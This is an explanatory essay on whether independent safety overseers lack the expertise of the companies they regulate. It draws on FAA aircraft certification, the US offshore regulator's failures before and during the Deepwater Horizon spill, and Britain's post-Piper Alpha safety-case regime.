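# The expertise gap between independent safety overseers and the companies they oversee

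## What the objection says, and what an overseer can lack

Safety oversight means that people who do not run a dangerous technology check whether it is safe. Government agencies approve aircraft designs, license nuclear plants and inspect offshore drilling rigs. Accident investigators come in after something goes wrong, and in some fields private evaluators do part of the checking. Here, *overseer* covers all of these. The *operator* is the company that designs, builds or runs the hazardous system, such as an oil company, an aircraft manufacturer or a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

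The usual reason for keeping overseer and operator apart is conflict of interest. An operator earns money when its plant runs or its aircraft sell, and it pays for every delay and redesign, while much of the harm from an accident falls on people outside the company. Even an honest engineer is badly placed to rule that a product should wait when their employer needs to ship it this year. Operators also have reasons to keep quiet about what they find. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004), a study of how regulators get information from industry, cites the tobacco companies, which are widely agreed to have known about the dangers of cigarettes decades before government did.

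The tobacco case also contains the standing objection to separation, since it was the companies that knew.

### The objection

Engineers learn a technology by working on it. They watch tests fail, argue about why, and develop a sense of which oddities matter. This sense never gets into a manual, and sociologists of science call it tacit knowledge. An overseer kept apart from the work does not acquire it, and whatever its staff knew when they joined goes out of date as designs change. Eventually the overseer has to ask the operator for the facts, so its check depends on what the company it is examining tells it.

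In *Watching the Watchmaker*, a study of how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft designs, Downer (2009) argues that money for more inspectors would not solve this problem. He writes that the agency would be badly placed to judge designs "even with infinite resources" because its staff lack "technical intimacy" with them.

Downer's example is the bird-strike test, which looks simple. Before the FAA approves a jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. Because engines are expensive, each test should reproduce the worst likely strike, so the rules require the bird to hit the engine at its most vulnerable point. On most modern engines the critical quantity is the stress on the leading edge of the fan blade, but a heavier or faster bird can move the weak spot to the blade's root, and on some blade designs twisting or bending matters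 more. The test uses a speed of 200 knots, about the speed of takeoff and landing, but critics want 250, the maximum allowed below 10,000 feet. The FAA replies that a faster bird would strain the blade less because of the way the blade slices it, which the pilots' association doubts. The rules don't settle these questions, which arise in just one test of one component. They call for judgment, and on Downer's account the people equipped to exercise it are mostly the manufacturers' own engineers.

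The argument is strong as an account of what an agency can know, but weaker as a prediction of accidents. Downer himself reports that of the 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991 whose causes investigators identified, only 12.5% came from a failure of the aircraft's design or systems. These figures are consistent with the FAA having checked something useful (Downer thinks it assesses the people who build aeroplanes instead of the aeroplanes), but also with manufacturers being able to build sound aircraft without it.

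### Data, staff and judgment

An overseer can lack information or expertise, and the two are easy to confuse. *Information asymmetry* means the operator has facts about the system that the overseer does not. An *expertise gap* means the overseer has fewer people who can interpret those facts than the operator has. An agency that has every file but nobody who can interpret them has an expertise gap and no information asymmetry.

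Coglianese and colleagues explain why both tend to favour the firm. Government scientists can match industry on general questions, such as how an air pollutant affects human health. They know less about particular products and plants because firms learn about those in the ordinary course of business, from their own tests and from customer and worker complaints. The firm's lead grows on questions about possible changes, such as how to cut an emission, what the cut would cost, and how long a redesign would take.

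An overseer can make up for what it lacks by relying on the operator in three ways. *Data dependence* is reliance on the operator's records. When the US Food and Drug Administration wanted to show that cigarette makers added nicotine, its own laboratory ran hundreds of tests that were useless, and the agency found much better evidence inside the industry. *Staff dependence* is reliance on the operator for skilled people, as when the FAA authorises engineers on a manufacturer's payroll to check designs on its behalf, which is called delegation. *Judgment dependence* is reliance on the operator's analysis of what the records mean. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that the agency had handed over practically all the approval work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its staff did not know the system well enough to help set the tests or verify the results.

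That review also found that delegation varied widely within the agency. Branches for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95% of test plans, while branches for aircraft structures, a much less innovative field, delegated the least. The same overseer, under the same rules, relied far more on delegation where the technology was new.

Which shortage an overseer suffers from makes a practical difference, and a small calculation shows how much. The numbers are invented, as an illustration and not as data. Suppose that 80% of an operator's hazards leave some trace in records that the overseer can see, that its staff recognise half of those as hazards, and that it acts on 70% of the ones they recognise. The chance that it catches a given hazard and does something about it is

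0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28.

Complete access to the records raises this to 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If access stays the same and the overseer instead hires people who recognise 90% of what they see, the result is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Better staff help much more than better access in this case, but only because recognition was the weakest factor. If an expert overseer sees just 20% of the hazards, better access helps far more than further training.

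### Getting facts from a firm that would rather keep them

Economists treat relationships of this kind as principal–agent problems. A principal wants an agent to do something, as a shareholder does with a manager or an insurer with a driver. The principal cannot see everything the agent does or know everything it knows, so the agent can put its own interests first. The textbook remedies are to reward results the principal can see or to pay for monitoring. Rewarding results works poorly for rare disasters. A badly run plant can go twenty years without an accident, so a clean record is weak evidence of care. That leaves monitoring, which requires expertise.

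An overseer also needs information, and Coglianese and colleagues doubt that demanding it from firms is enough. The legislature has to grant the power to demand it, and often has not. The agency has to know what to ask for. A firm can contest a demand through several stages of review, and a firm that complies tends to hand over only what was requested. This is worst for an overseer with an expertise gap, which may not know enough to ask for what it needs.

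They then treat the industry's side as a game in which two firms know the same awkward fact. If both stay silent, neither faces new rules, and each gets its best outcome. If one talks, the other does better by talking too. When the firms stand to gain and lose equally, each expects the other to see this, so both stay silent. This breaks down when their interests differ, since a firm that can control the hazard cheaply may welcome a rule that costs its rivals more. The regulator's job is to find or create such differences and to protect the firm that talks from retaliation by the others. This works best through informal and rather private contact. If they are right, an overseer that keeps its interests separate from the operator's can still lose a good deal by avoiding close contact.

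*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model in which an agency learns about its field only by watching the firm regulate itself. As policy grows more complex, the model's outcomes move closer to what the firm prefers. When the agency and the firm want different things, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, because the agency may use the results against it. These conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that the agency cannot learn in any other way, which does not fully hold for an overseer that runs its own tests or calculations.

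An operator can also weaken oversight by supplying too much information rather than withholding it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how this happens to US agencies that write rules. These agencies must consider everything that interested parties send them, and the law sets almost no limit on the amount. A well-funded industry can keep sending technical comments, memoranda and petitions until the agency's staff can barely keep up and poorer groups, which might have pointed out what mattered, drop out. Wagner calls the result information capture. It affects even officials who are determined to resist it, and in her view it can happen without anyone planning it.

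Her main examples are pollution rules, so applying her point to inspecting a reactor or an aircraft takes some extrapolation. But her point exposes a weakness in the calculation above, which treated access and recognition as unrelated. Suppose full access gives the staff so many documents that the share of hazards they recognise drops from 50% to 40%. The result is 1.0 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, the same as the overseer's starting figure.

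### Capture, and why it is a separate charge

Commentators often blame failures of oversight on *regulatory capture*, meaning that the overseer has come to serve the industry it oversees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) think commentators do this far too readily, and offer a stricter definition. Regulation is captured when an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Anyone alleging capture should therefore be able to say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it and that the industry intended this shift and plausibly caused at least part of it. Showing that firms had a motive or benefited from the outcome is not enough.

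They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under *weak* capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. The kind most relevant to safety is what they call *corrosive* capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement made laxer than the law intended.

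By this standard, an overseer can depend heavily on an operator without being captured by it. Coglianese and colleagues quote the legal scholar Steven Croley's suggestion that agencies that rely on industry for information become "unwittingly biased" towards it over time. Carpenter and Moss would not count that bias as capture if no firm set out to produce it. They also would not count what Wagner calls information capture when nobody intended it.

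Capture and the expertise gap need different remedies. Tougher ethics rules do not help an honest inspector who cannot follow the operator's calculations. A ban on hiring from industry, a natural response to capture, may well leave the agency with fewer people who can follow them. Training will not fix an agency's unwillingness to act. In the first illustration, capture would mainly affect the last factor, the share of recognised hazards that the overseer acts on, and the expertise gap would mainly affect the one before it.

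Honesty and effort are still not enough if the overseer takes its conclusions from the operator. In a second example, also with invented numbers, the operator's safety check and the overseer's check each miss 10% of hazards. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a hazard is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the overseer copies the operator's analysis, its check adds nothing and 10% of hazards get through. If it copies for half the hazards and works independently on the rest, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5% get through, more than five times as many as with two fully independent checks.

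The best reply to the objection uses the same arithmetic. Suppose an overseer is much worse than the operator and misses 40% of hazards. If its mistakes are independent of the operator's, both will miss 0.1 × 0.4, or 4%, of hazards, which is better than the more skilled overseer managed by copying half the time. An overseer can therefore be useful without knowing as much as the operator, but it needs to do some analysis of its own. This is the argument for *confirmatory analysis*, in which the overseer runs its own calculation or test to check the operator's result. Full independence is hard to achieve, though, because engineers on both sides may have had the same training and may use the same software and test data, so they tend to miss the same things.

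### What to ask of a failure

An accident under a separate overseer does not by itself support the objection. It also matters what the overseer lacked, which might be records, people or its own analysis, and why it lacked it. Separation is only one possible reason. An agency that pays far less than industry will struggle to keep engineers however it is organised, and a legislature can fix that with a bigger budget. The technology may also have changed too fast. Coglianese and colleagues quote the economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz, who observed that in a rapidly changing environment the information a regulator gathers may have only "limited relevance" by the time it arrives. Or the operator may have withheld something that the overseer's staff would have understood. The objection is most convincing where an overseer had money, time and access but still could not judge what it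 was looking at.

The objection also depends on the knowledge existing somewhere inside the company, as it often does. But firms can have good reason not to find out about a hazard if doing so would bring pressure to make expensive changes, as Coglianese and colleagues point out. With a new technology, they may not know yet, as Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, says of AI developers. Where the operator knew no more about the hazard than anyone else, moving the overseer closer to the operator would not have helped.

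## The Deepwater Horizon blowout and the US offshore regulator

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well, which BP was drilling in about 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig Transocean was operating for BP. The rig sank two days later. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, and BP took 87 days to stop the flow.

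The overseer was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), a bureau of the US Interior Department. It leased areas of seabed to oil companies, approved their drilling plans and inspected their rigs and platforms. It also collected the government's income from lease sales and oil royalties. Danielle Brian of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Congress in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian* that the department set up MMS in 1982 to collect royalties, after a commission found that the Geological Survey could not manage the job. Although MMS was separate from BP, the presidential commission on the spill thought this role gave it a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", as quoted in *Blame to go around* in the magazine Safety+Health.

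### What MMS could check on a deepwater well

MMS checked wells in two main ways. Its engineers reviewed applications to drill, and later applications to change what they had approved. Its inspectors flew out by helicopter to look at equipment and records. Neither gave the agency much information about the cement job or the negative-pressure test, the two steps that mattered most at Macondo.

An oil well is a hole lined with steel pipe, called casing. After lowering the last string of casing, the crew pumps cement down the inside and out at the bottom, so that it rises into the gap between pipe and rock. Once set, the cement has to keep oil and gas in the rock from entering the well. The cement at the Macondo well failed to do this, which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) identifies as the root technical cause of the blowout. The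 plan called for an unusually small volume of cement, and some internal tests at Halliburton, the cement contractor, had shown that the mixture was unstable.

A crew uses the negative-pressure test to find out whether the cement has sealed the well. During drilling, heavy mud fills the well, and its weight holds back the oil and gas. Before the rig leaves, the crew replaces much of that mud with lighter seawater, so they need to know that the well will stay sealed without the mud's weight. To test this, they lower the pressure inside the well below the pressure in the rock. If the pressure then climbs or fluid keeps coming out, the well is leaking.

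The test at Macondo clearly showed a leak, according to the chief counsel's team. BP's well site leaders misread it, partly because they accepted an implausible explanation from experienced Transocean crew members. Rig personnel then missed several more signs in the last hour before the blowout.

The National Commission's report on the MMS failure (2011) points out that MMS did not require a negative-pressure test or set out how to do one, and that it had no detailed rules on testing the cement. An engineer reviewing BP's application therefore had no standard to hold it to for either test. BP also kept changing its procedures until the last minute, so even an engineer who had studied the paperwork carefully could have known little about what the crew would do.

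The negative-pressure test at Macondo took an afternoon and part of an evening, and an inspector would have had to be on the rig then to see it. MMS inspectors watched an operation only if it was under way when they arrived, and some operators stopped work until they had left, according to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *A New Horizon* (2010). In 2009 the Gulf region carried out 561 drilling inspections, and about 100 rigs were working there. That is between five and six inspections per rig if the rigs worked all year, although the informal policy was one a month.

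Even where MMS had a rule, its engineers could waive it by granting a "departure". The Inspector General counted 2,414 departures in the 3,370 drilling applications that the Gulf region had approved since 2005, and a fifth of the applications had at least one. Several departures concerned the blind shear ram, a pair of blades in the blowout preventer (the stack of emergency valves on top of the well) that cuts through the drill pipe and seals the hole. The rules required a test every 7 days, but engineers let some operators wait 14. Operators often left out the required justification, and the Inspector General's team could not tell whether the alternatives were as safe.

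MMS also relied on the industry to write rules. *How MMS's partnership with industry led to failure* (Eilperin and Higham, 2010) describes a regulation on controlling undersea pressures that the agency finalised two weeks after the blowout. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade group, had supplied the language, as it had dozens of times before. This is judgment dependence at an early stage, since the operators' representatives had decided what counted as adequate before any inspector checked.

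### The inspectors

After the accident, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar asked the Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board, made up of three senior officials, to review the agency. The board's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010) and the Inspector General's evaluation draw on the same fieldwork, so they shouldn't count as two independent findings. The fieldwork included interviews with more than 140 employees and surveys of nearly 400.

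The Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. It was also short of people who knew the newer equipment. Deepwater rigs grew from 19% of the rigs in the Gulf in 2000 to 37% in 2009, but new inspectors still learned mainly by following older ones. Depending on the office, this could last two months or two and a half years, and they didn't need to pass an exam or earn a certificate before working alone. Only 39% of the inspectors who answered a survey thought they had enough training. Some told the Inspector General's team that they relied on company representatives to explain the technology at the facilities they were inspecting.

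The inspectors' written guidance was also poor. They had no handbook, and the national checklist had not kept up with changes in technology. The drilling inspection form had no space for the results of safety-device tests, so inspectors wrote them under "Remarks". The Bureau of Land Management, which inspects oil wells on land for the same department, had a certification programme with classroom teaching and an exam. One offshore inspector who took it said they had learned more in that year than in nine years with MMS.

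MMS struggled to recruit inspectors because industry paid more, but it also created some of the obstacles itself. It left inspectors out of its student-loan repayment scheme because managers thought the job was easy to fill, and it did not pay them extra for hazardous work, although they might have qualified for a 25% supplement. Its staffing plan listed contracting and human-resources specialists as critical to its mission, but not inspectors. MMS had no proper training programme, so it looked for people who already had experience, and most of them came from the oil industry.

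Inspectors who found a violation had little leverage over the company. The maximum civil penalty was $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent between $500,000 and $1 million a day running a facility. According to the Safety Oversight Board, MMS issued 2,298 violation notices in 2009 and referred 87 for civil penalties. Inspectors could also order equipment or a whole facility to shut down, which cost companies far more than a fine and was often the best deterrent available. Several inspectors said managers failed to support them when companies complained.

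William Reilly, co-chairman of the presidential commission, said that federal regulators and inspectors had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology (Government Executive, *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill*, 2010). His criticism is fair, but it leaves open whether they could have kept up with more people and better training.

### "Hire one of the major oil companies"

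The clearest evidence that the government depended on industry expertise comes from the months after the blowout, when it had strong reason to want its own view. The main account of those months, *Stopping the Spill*, is a draft paper by the staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and relies heavily on confidential interviews.

BP had only two tested ways of stopping a deepwater blowout. Closing the blowout preventer failed, and drilling a second well to intersect the first would take about 100 days. Teams at BP's Houston headquarters therefore worked in parallel to try to invent other methods, with almost unlimited money. The regulator, MMS, had at most four or five people there. One of them, who said it was like standing in a hurricane, worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the BP engineering meetings he was meant to attend.

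Officials at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) checked whether BP's procedures were hazardous or broke the rules. They did not ask whether a plan was likely to work or suggest alternatives. One MMS employee thought the industry had ten times the expertise the agency could bring to the problem. Another said he could count on one hand the colleagues he would trust with the major decisions. When senior Interior Department officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over the operation, both said they would hire a major oil company.

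The first major attempt to contain the oil after the work on the blowout preventer showed what officials missed in this kind of review. In early May, BP lowered a 98-ton steel dome over the larger leak, intending to pipe the oil up to a ship. Gas mixing with cold seawater can form an icy slush called hydrates. BP had planned for hydrates once the dome was in place, but not while it was being lowered. They blocked the opening, and the dome began to float up towards the ships. BP had told Interior's leadership that the chance of success was "Medium/High", although a BP executive later said its engineers had put it at 50% at best. Experts elsewhere in the industry told the commission's staff that failure had been widely expected, but the officials who approved the plan had not reviewed how BP would deal with hydrates or checked its forecast.

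### The national laboratories

In early May, scientists and engineers from the Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore government laboratories began helping BP in Houston. On 10 May, President Obama told Energy Secretary Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics, to form a team as well. Chu's advisers included an MIT engineer who had worked on drilling design, a former head of petroleum engineering at Berkeley, and Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. Some of the group had oil experience, but many had to learn deepwater engineering as they went.

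Officials also needed data from BP, which answered questions but did not volunteer information. They therefore had to know what to ask for, which is the difficulty Coglianese and colleagues describe. The government's own organisation made this worse. The laboratory team worked on the eighteenth floor of BP's building and MMS on the third, and one MMS official who spent over two months there never dealt with the laboratory team. A formal system for requesting information from BP was not running until mid-June.

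Neither side had a good figure for how fast the oil was coming out. From 26 to 28 May BP attempted a "top kill", pumping heavy mud into the top of the well fast enough to force the oil back down. BP's vice-president of engineering, Paul Tooms, recalled that this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were flowing. The laboratory engineers used the government's official estimate of 5,000 in their model, but the government later put the flow in early May at about 60,000. This second model was therefore of little use as a check.

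The top kill failed. When BP's engineers met overnight to work out why, officials from MMS and the Coast Guard walked in and said they had a right to be there, which surprised the BP staff. BP's leading explanation was that the mud had escaped through rupture disks, weak points built into one of the outer casings to relieve pressure. If those disks had given way, closing the well at the top could push oil out sideways through the rock and up through the seabed, where it would be nearly impossible to contain. The laboratories concluded from their own analysis that only a fraction of the mud could have escaped that way, but agreed that the danger was plausible. BP and the government gave up on capping the well and concentrated on collecting the oil. Several government scientists later told the commission's staff that the oil had more likely just been flowing too fast for the mud.

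After this the government's team began to change decisions. The scientists made BP plan for worst cases, and from 19 June BP had to submit each containment decision for review before acting. Garwin had suggested collecting oil through the side pipes of the blowout preventer, and BP built a system on one of them that could handle 10,000 barrels a day. The government also pressed BP to fit two accurate pressure sensors to the new cap, which BP was now preparing after all. These sensors could be wrong by 2 pounds per square inch (psi), compared with 400 psi for the old gauge on the blowout preventer.

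Government scientists then worked out how to close the cap safely. They calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before any reached the seabed, and the government set the limit at 20,000. They used this limit to decide how long the test closure could last at different pressures. If the pressure stayed below 6,000 psi, the well was probably badly damaged and BP would have to reopen it within six hours. Between 6,000 and 7,500 psi, BP could keep it closed for 24 hours while everyone studied the data. Above 7,500 psi, a leak was unlikely, and the test could run for 48 hours. About two hours before the test was due, engineers from Exxon and Shell raised risks that neither BP nor the government had considered, and the government postponed the test for a day to look into them.

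BP closed the cap on 15 July, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi. Chu's advisers met that afternoon and agreed within an hour and a half that oil was leaking into the rock and that BP should reopen the well. Lars Herbst, the MMS regional director, who had not been at the meeting, looked at the readings and agreed with BP that the well should stay closed overnight. Kevin Cook, a Coast Guard admiral, then persuaded the others to keep it closed that night by reminding them that they had already agreed what to do with a reading in the middle range.

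Paul Hsieh, a scientist at the US Geological Survey in California, built a model of the oil reservoir using a colleague's phone photo of the pressure curve. He found that the expected pressure of 7,500 psi was based on an incomplete picture of the reservoir and on readings from the old gauge. With the new readings and a flow of 55,000 barrels a day, his model reproduced the observed pressure without assuming a significant leak. The next morning BP and Hsieh both presented explanations, and the well stayed shut. Participants disagree about which presentation mattered more.

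Hsieh's work is a good example of confirmatory analysis because it gave officials a reason to accept BP's conclusion without relying on BP's argument, although his model did use BP's estimate of how much oil the reservoir had originally held. The episode also makes it harder to rank the participants by expertise. The official from the discredited regulator made the right decision, at least for that night, when the distinguished advisers were ready to reopen a sound well.

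The help had drawbacks. Tooms complained that the scientists slowed the work and thought about risk differently from engineers. Some of the laboratory staff in Houston agreed that the advisers could be a distraction, citing a pressure gauge that BP fitted to a collection device at the advisers' request. The gauge tied up an underwater vehicle for days and was probably stuck in one position. But the scientists had good reason to distrust BP's handling of risk, because its well had just blown out.

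### How far Macondo supports the objection

The containment effort supports the objection that a separate overseer will end up relying on the operator. MMS could not judge the BP plans it had the power to approve. Even the national laboratories needed BP's records, its equipment, and time with its engineers before they could contribute much. The commission's staff judged that effective oversight began in late May, about five weeks after the blowout. Reaching that point for a single well took a president's authority and three national laboratories.

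The blowout gives much less support to the objection, which assumes that the operator knows what the overseer doesn't. On the rig, the operator's people got it wrong. Halliburton had the worrying cement results but seems not to have reviewed them properly. Transocean had changed the plumbing of the blowout preventer without recording it properly, so engineers spent nearly ten days trying to close one valve through a panel that controlled another. The chief counsel's team traced all the technical failures to management. An overseer did not need BP's knowledge of deepwater geology to require a negative-pressure test with written criteria for passing it, or to insist that someone on shore review the result.

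MMS was also close to the industry it oversaw. Many of its inspectors had worked in the industry or had relatives there, and one arrived at a platform to find that the company had flown in his brother as its compliance officer. Companies also provided much of the inspectors' training. The inspectors' lack of expertise despite these ties suggests that contact with operators is not enough to produce it.

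Lack of funding explains much of the gap. According to a consultant's figures quoted by the Safety Oversight Board, offshore leasing grew by 200% from 1982, while the agency's staffing fell by 36% from 1983. Leasing per employee therefore rose nearly fivefold (3 ÷ 0.64). According to the summary in Oil & Gas IQ's *Regulatory failures*, the presidential commission identified the root cause as years of resistance to stronger rules and to funding for the regulator, and blamed industry, members of Congress and several administrations.

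A comparison within MMS supports the same conclusion. The Pacific region had five inspectors for 23 facilities. It made 92% of its inspections unannounced, against less than 3% in the Gulf, and it had a written manual. Both regions were equally separate from the companies. The comparison is imperfect, because a few long-established platforms are easier to watch than thousands of facilities and a deepwater drilling boom. And although having more inspectors per facility gave the Pacific region better inspections, its staff still relied on operators' interpretations of the oil fields because they lacked the time to do their own studies.

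Some of the regulator's failures came from a lack of will, not a lack of knowledge. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) describes a consultant's warning, six years earlier, that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water. MMS required no changes. The agency's interest in selling leases helps explain its inaction, but it would take more evidence to call this capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense.

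### Splitting the agency

Salazar dealt with the conflicting mission first. On 19 May 2010, with oil still flowing, he ordered the department to divide MMS into three. One bureau would manage leasing, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) would oversee safety, and an office would collect the revenue. Safety and leasing were less fully separated from each other than from revenue, because both bureaus would still report to the same assistant secretary, while the revenue office would report to a different one. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) lists the precedents for moving safety oversight away from officials who promote an industry, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Britain's offshore safety division.

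Reorganisation could make an agency more willing to act on what it found, but it could not teach inspectors how a blowout preventer works or raise their pay to match an oil company's. To address those problems, the Safety Oversight Board recommended a certification programme, more specialist inspectors and a review of hazard pay and student-loan help, though it acknowledged that some of its proposals depended on new funding. The commission's staff suggested that the government build up its own expertise in petroleum engineering and agree in advance how to use outside experts in an emergency. Other models, including the safety case that Britain adopted after the Piper Alpha disaster and the peer-review institute run by the US nuclear industry, also need people who can judge whether an argument is sound.

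The board also wanted operators to tell the agency when critical operations were due, so that inspectors could watch them. An inspector watching the negative-pressure test at Macondo would still have had to recognize that it had failed, and say so to experienced people on the rig who thought it had passed.

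## North Sea oil after Piper Alpha: making the operator prove safety

Britain had rebuilt its offshore oversight two decades before Macondo, after a deadlier accident. Piper Alpha was an Occidental Petroleum platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On 6 July 1988 its night shift tried to start a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing. Liquid hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, fire spread through the platform, and 167 men died.

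The government asked Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to hold a public inquiry. In his report of November 1990, he blamed Occidental's management first, but he also severely criticized the overseer, the safety directorate of the UK Department of Energy.

### What the inspectors missed

The department's inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987. They returned on 28 June 1988, eight days before the explosion, according to declassified cabinet minutes reported by Energy Voice. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (quoted in Vielvoye, 1990, Oil & Gas Journal). The inspectors had missed several deficiencies that he thought were easy to find.

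The evidence at the inquiry suggests that Piper Alpha's safety problems were easy to find before the disaster. Platforms use a permit-to-work system so that one crew does not start equipment another crew has taken apart. Occidental's permit system had already broken down in an accident that killed a man in September 1987, yet managers took the lack of complaints as a sign that it was working. The crew switched the diesel fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, although an audit had recommended that they stop. Scale had clogged many of the nozzles meant to spray water on a fire, and Occidental had long known about the problem.

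An inspector could have found these problems without Downer's "technical intimacy". Asking for the audit and checking whether anyone had acted on it would have exposed the problem with the pumps.

The Department of Energy had very few safety inspectors. Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the opposition MP Frank Dobson raised this with the energy secretary, John Wakeham, on the day Cullen's report came out. Dobson said the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, or about 27 each, and that nine of the 46 jobs in its safety section were vacant. He also quoted Cullen's description of the inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham replied that the department now had 60 inspectors, twice as many as in 1980, and had raised their pay by 23% because of stiff competition for their skills. In a later exchange, recorded in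 Hansard's *North Sea Safety*, another MP said that half the inspectors' posts had been vacant at the time of the disaster. The figures do not match, probably because they cover different posts and dates.

Cullen did not think that more inspectors would have been enough. The department's inspectors checked a sample of the equipment, and he doubted that such checks could ever show whether a company was managing safety well. Wakeham told Parliament that Cullen had not questioned inspection "in its own terms", which is hard to reconcile with the passage saying the inspections were of little use. But both agreed that the department had looked too much at hardware and too little at management.

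### Why oversight moved

The Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and safety, much as MMS was in the United States. Critics saw a conflict of interest. According to Wakeham, however, Cullen found no evidence that the department had put production before safety, and did not base his recommendation on independence.

He recommended, on balance, a single offshore regulator within the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the agency that already oversaw large industrial plants on land. A government committee had reached the opposite conclusion in 1980. Wakeham said that the offshore industry had since become more complex and that HSE had become better able to deal with it. Another MP argued that putting scarce specialists in one organisation would make the best use of them. On this reasoning, moving oversight further from the department that dealt with the oil companies would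 increase the regulator's expertise, contrary to the standing objection that independent overseers lack it.

Some MPs still thought it important for the inspectors to be near the industry. In a debate reported in Hansard (1991), Alex Salmond wanted the new inspectorate based in north-east Scotland, where it would have more contact with offshore workers and know more about the industry. The chairman of HSE's governing commission planned to increase staff in Aberdeen substantially but thought moving everyone there would be too disruptive.

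### How a safety case works

The larger change came in May 1993, when new regulations began requiring the operator or owner of every installation to write a *safety case*, a documented argument that the installation is acceptably safe, and submit it for acceptance. HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* describes this requirement as Cullen's central recommendation. Parliament has since replaced the regulations, but the basic procedure remains.

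The operator first identifies the major accident hazards, such as a gas explosion or a blowout. It then describes the equipment and procedures that control each one, how managers check that the controls work, where people can shelter during a fire, and how they will evacuate. Cullen wanted most of the new rules to set a goal and let the operator choose how to meet it, where older rules might have specified a particular type of valve. He thought the old rules were out of date and that they encouraged companies to comply instead of thinking about safety.

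Next, the operator has to argue that the remaining risks are *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). This means it must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

This leaves much room for judgment, as an example with invented numbers shows. A fire wall costs £1 million and would halve the chance of a fire that would kill 50 people on a platform with 20 years left to run. If the operator puts the chance of the fire at 1 in 10,000 a year, the wall prevents 50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 deaths, at a cost of £20 million per death prevented. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the wall prevents 0.5 deaths, at £2 million each. An operator could make a fair case for leaving the wall out at £20 million per death prevented, but would struggle to at £2 million. The decision therefore depends on the operator's estimate of how often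 a rare fire happens.

The operator also lists its safety-critical equipment, meaning the parts whose failure could cause a major accident or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. An independent and competent person, the verifier, examines this equipment and reports on whether it is suitable and in good condition. Outside checking existed before the disaster. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1988), a separate certifying authority, not the department's own inspectors, had been responsible for checking Piper Alpha's structural fire safety. Under the new arrangements the operator appoints and pays the verifier, so the verifier's independence depends on professional standards and on HSE's oversight of the arrangement.

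Finally, the operator sends the case to HSE, whose specialists question it and can require changes. A new installation may not start work until HSE has accepted its case, and the operator must revise the case when circumstances change significantly. HSE's work continues after acceptance. Wakeham described its role as probing the operator's assessments, auditing the operator's monitoring and testing the actual results.

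### Who has to know what

The safety case addresses Coglianese and colleagues' worry about agencies that do not know what to ask for. The operator has to look for hazards and set them out without being asked, and it cannot run the platform if it refuses. Occidental's senior managers did not know how badly their permit system was working, so the Department of Energy would not have found out by demanding their records. A safety case requires the operator to show how it checks its permits, so it has to carry out those checks.

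An overseer reading a safety case still faces the expertise gap, and in some ways a harder version of it. An inspector with a checklist can mark each item as met or not, but an assessor has to follow a long technical argument written by people who know the platform better, and notice what they left out, such as a hazard. The assessor also can't tell from the figure alone whether an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is correct.

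The first round of safety cases was a heavy load for the inspectors because the operators of existing installations all faced the same deadline. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* records that 215 cases came in, all but one on time. The government was still hiring inspectors. More than a third of their posts had been empty at the start of 1991, according to the MP who had complained about vacancies at the time of the disaster, and Wakeham promised a major recruitment programme and more training.

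### Deaths, leaks and inspections since

Deaths on British installations have become rare. HSE figures reported by Oil & Gas Advancement show eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15. HSE (2022) counted four in the ten years to 2021 and none in 2021.

These figures count mostly everyday accidents, such as falls, but safety cases exist to prevent disasters. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations took effect. Even if such disasters happened once every 33 years on average, though, there would be a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of seeing none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026.

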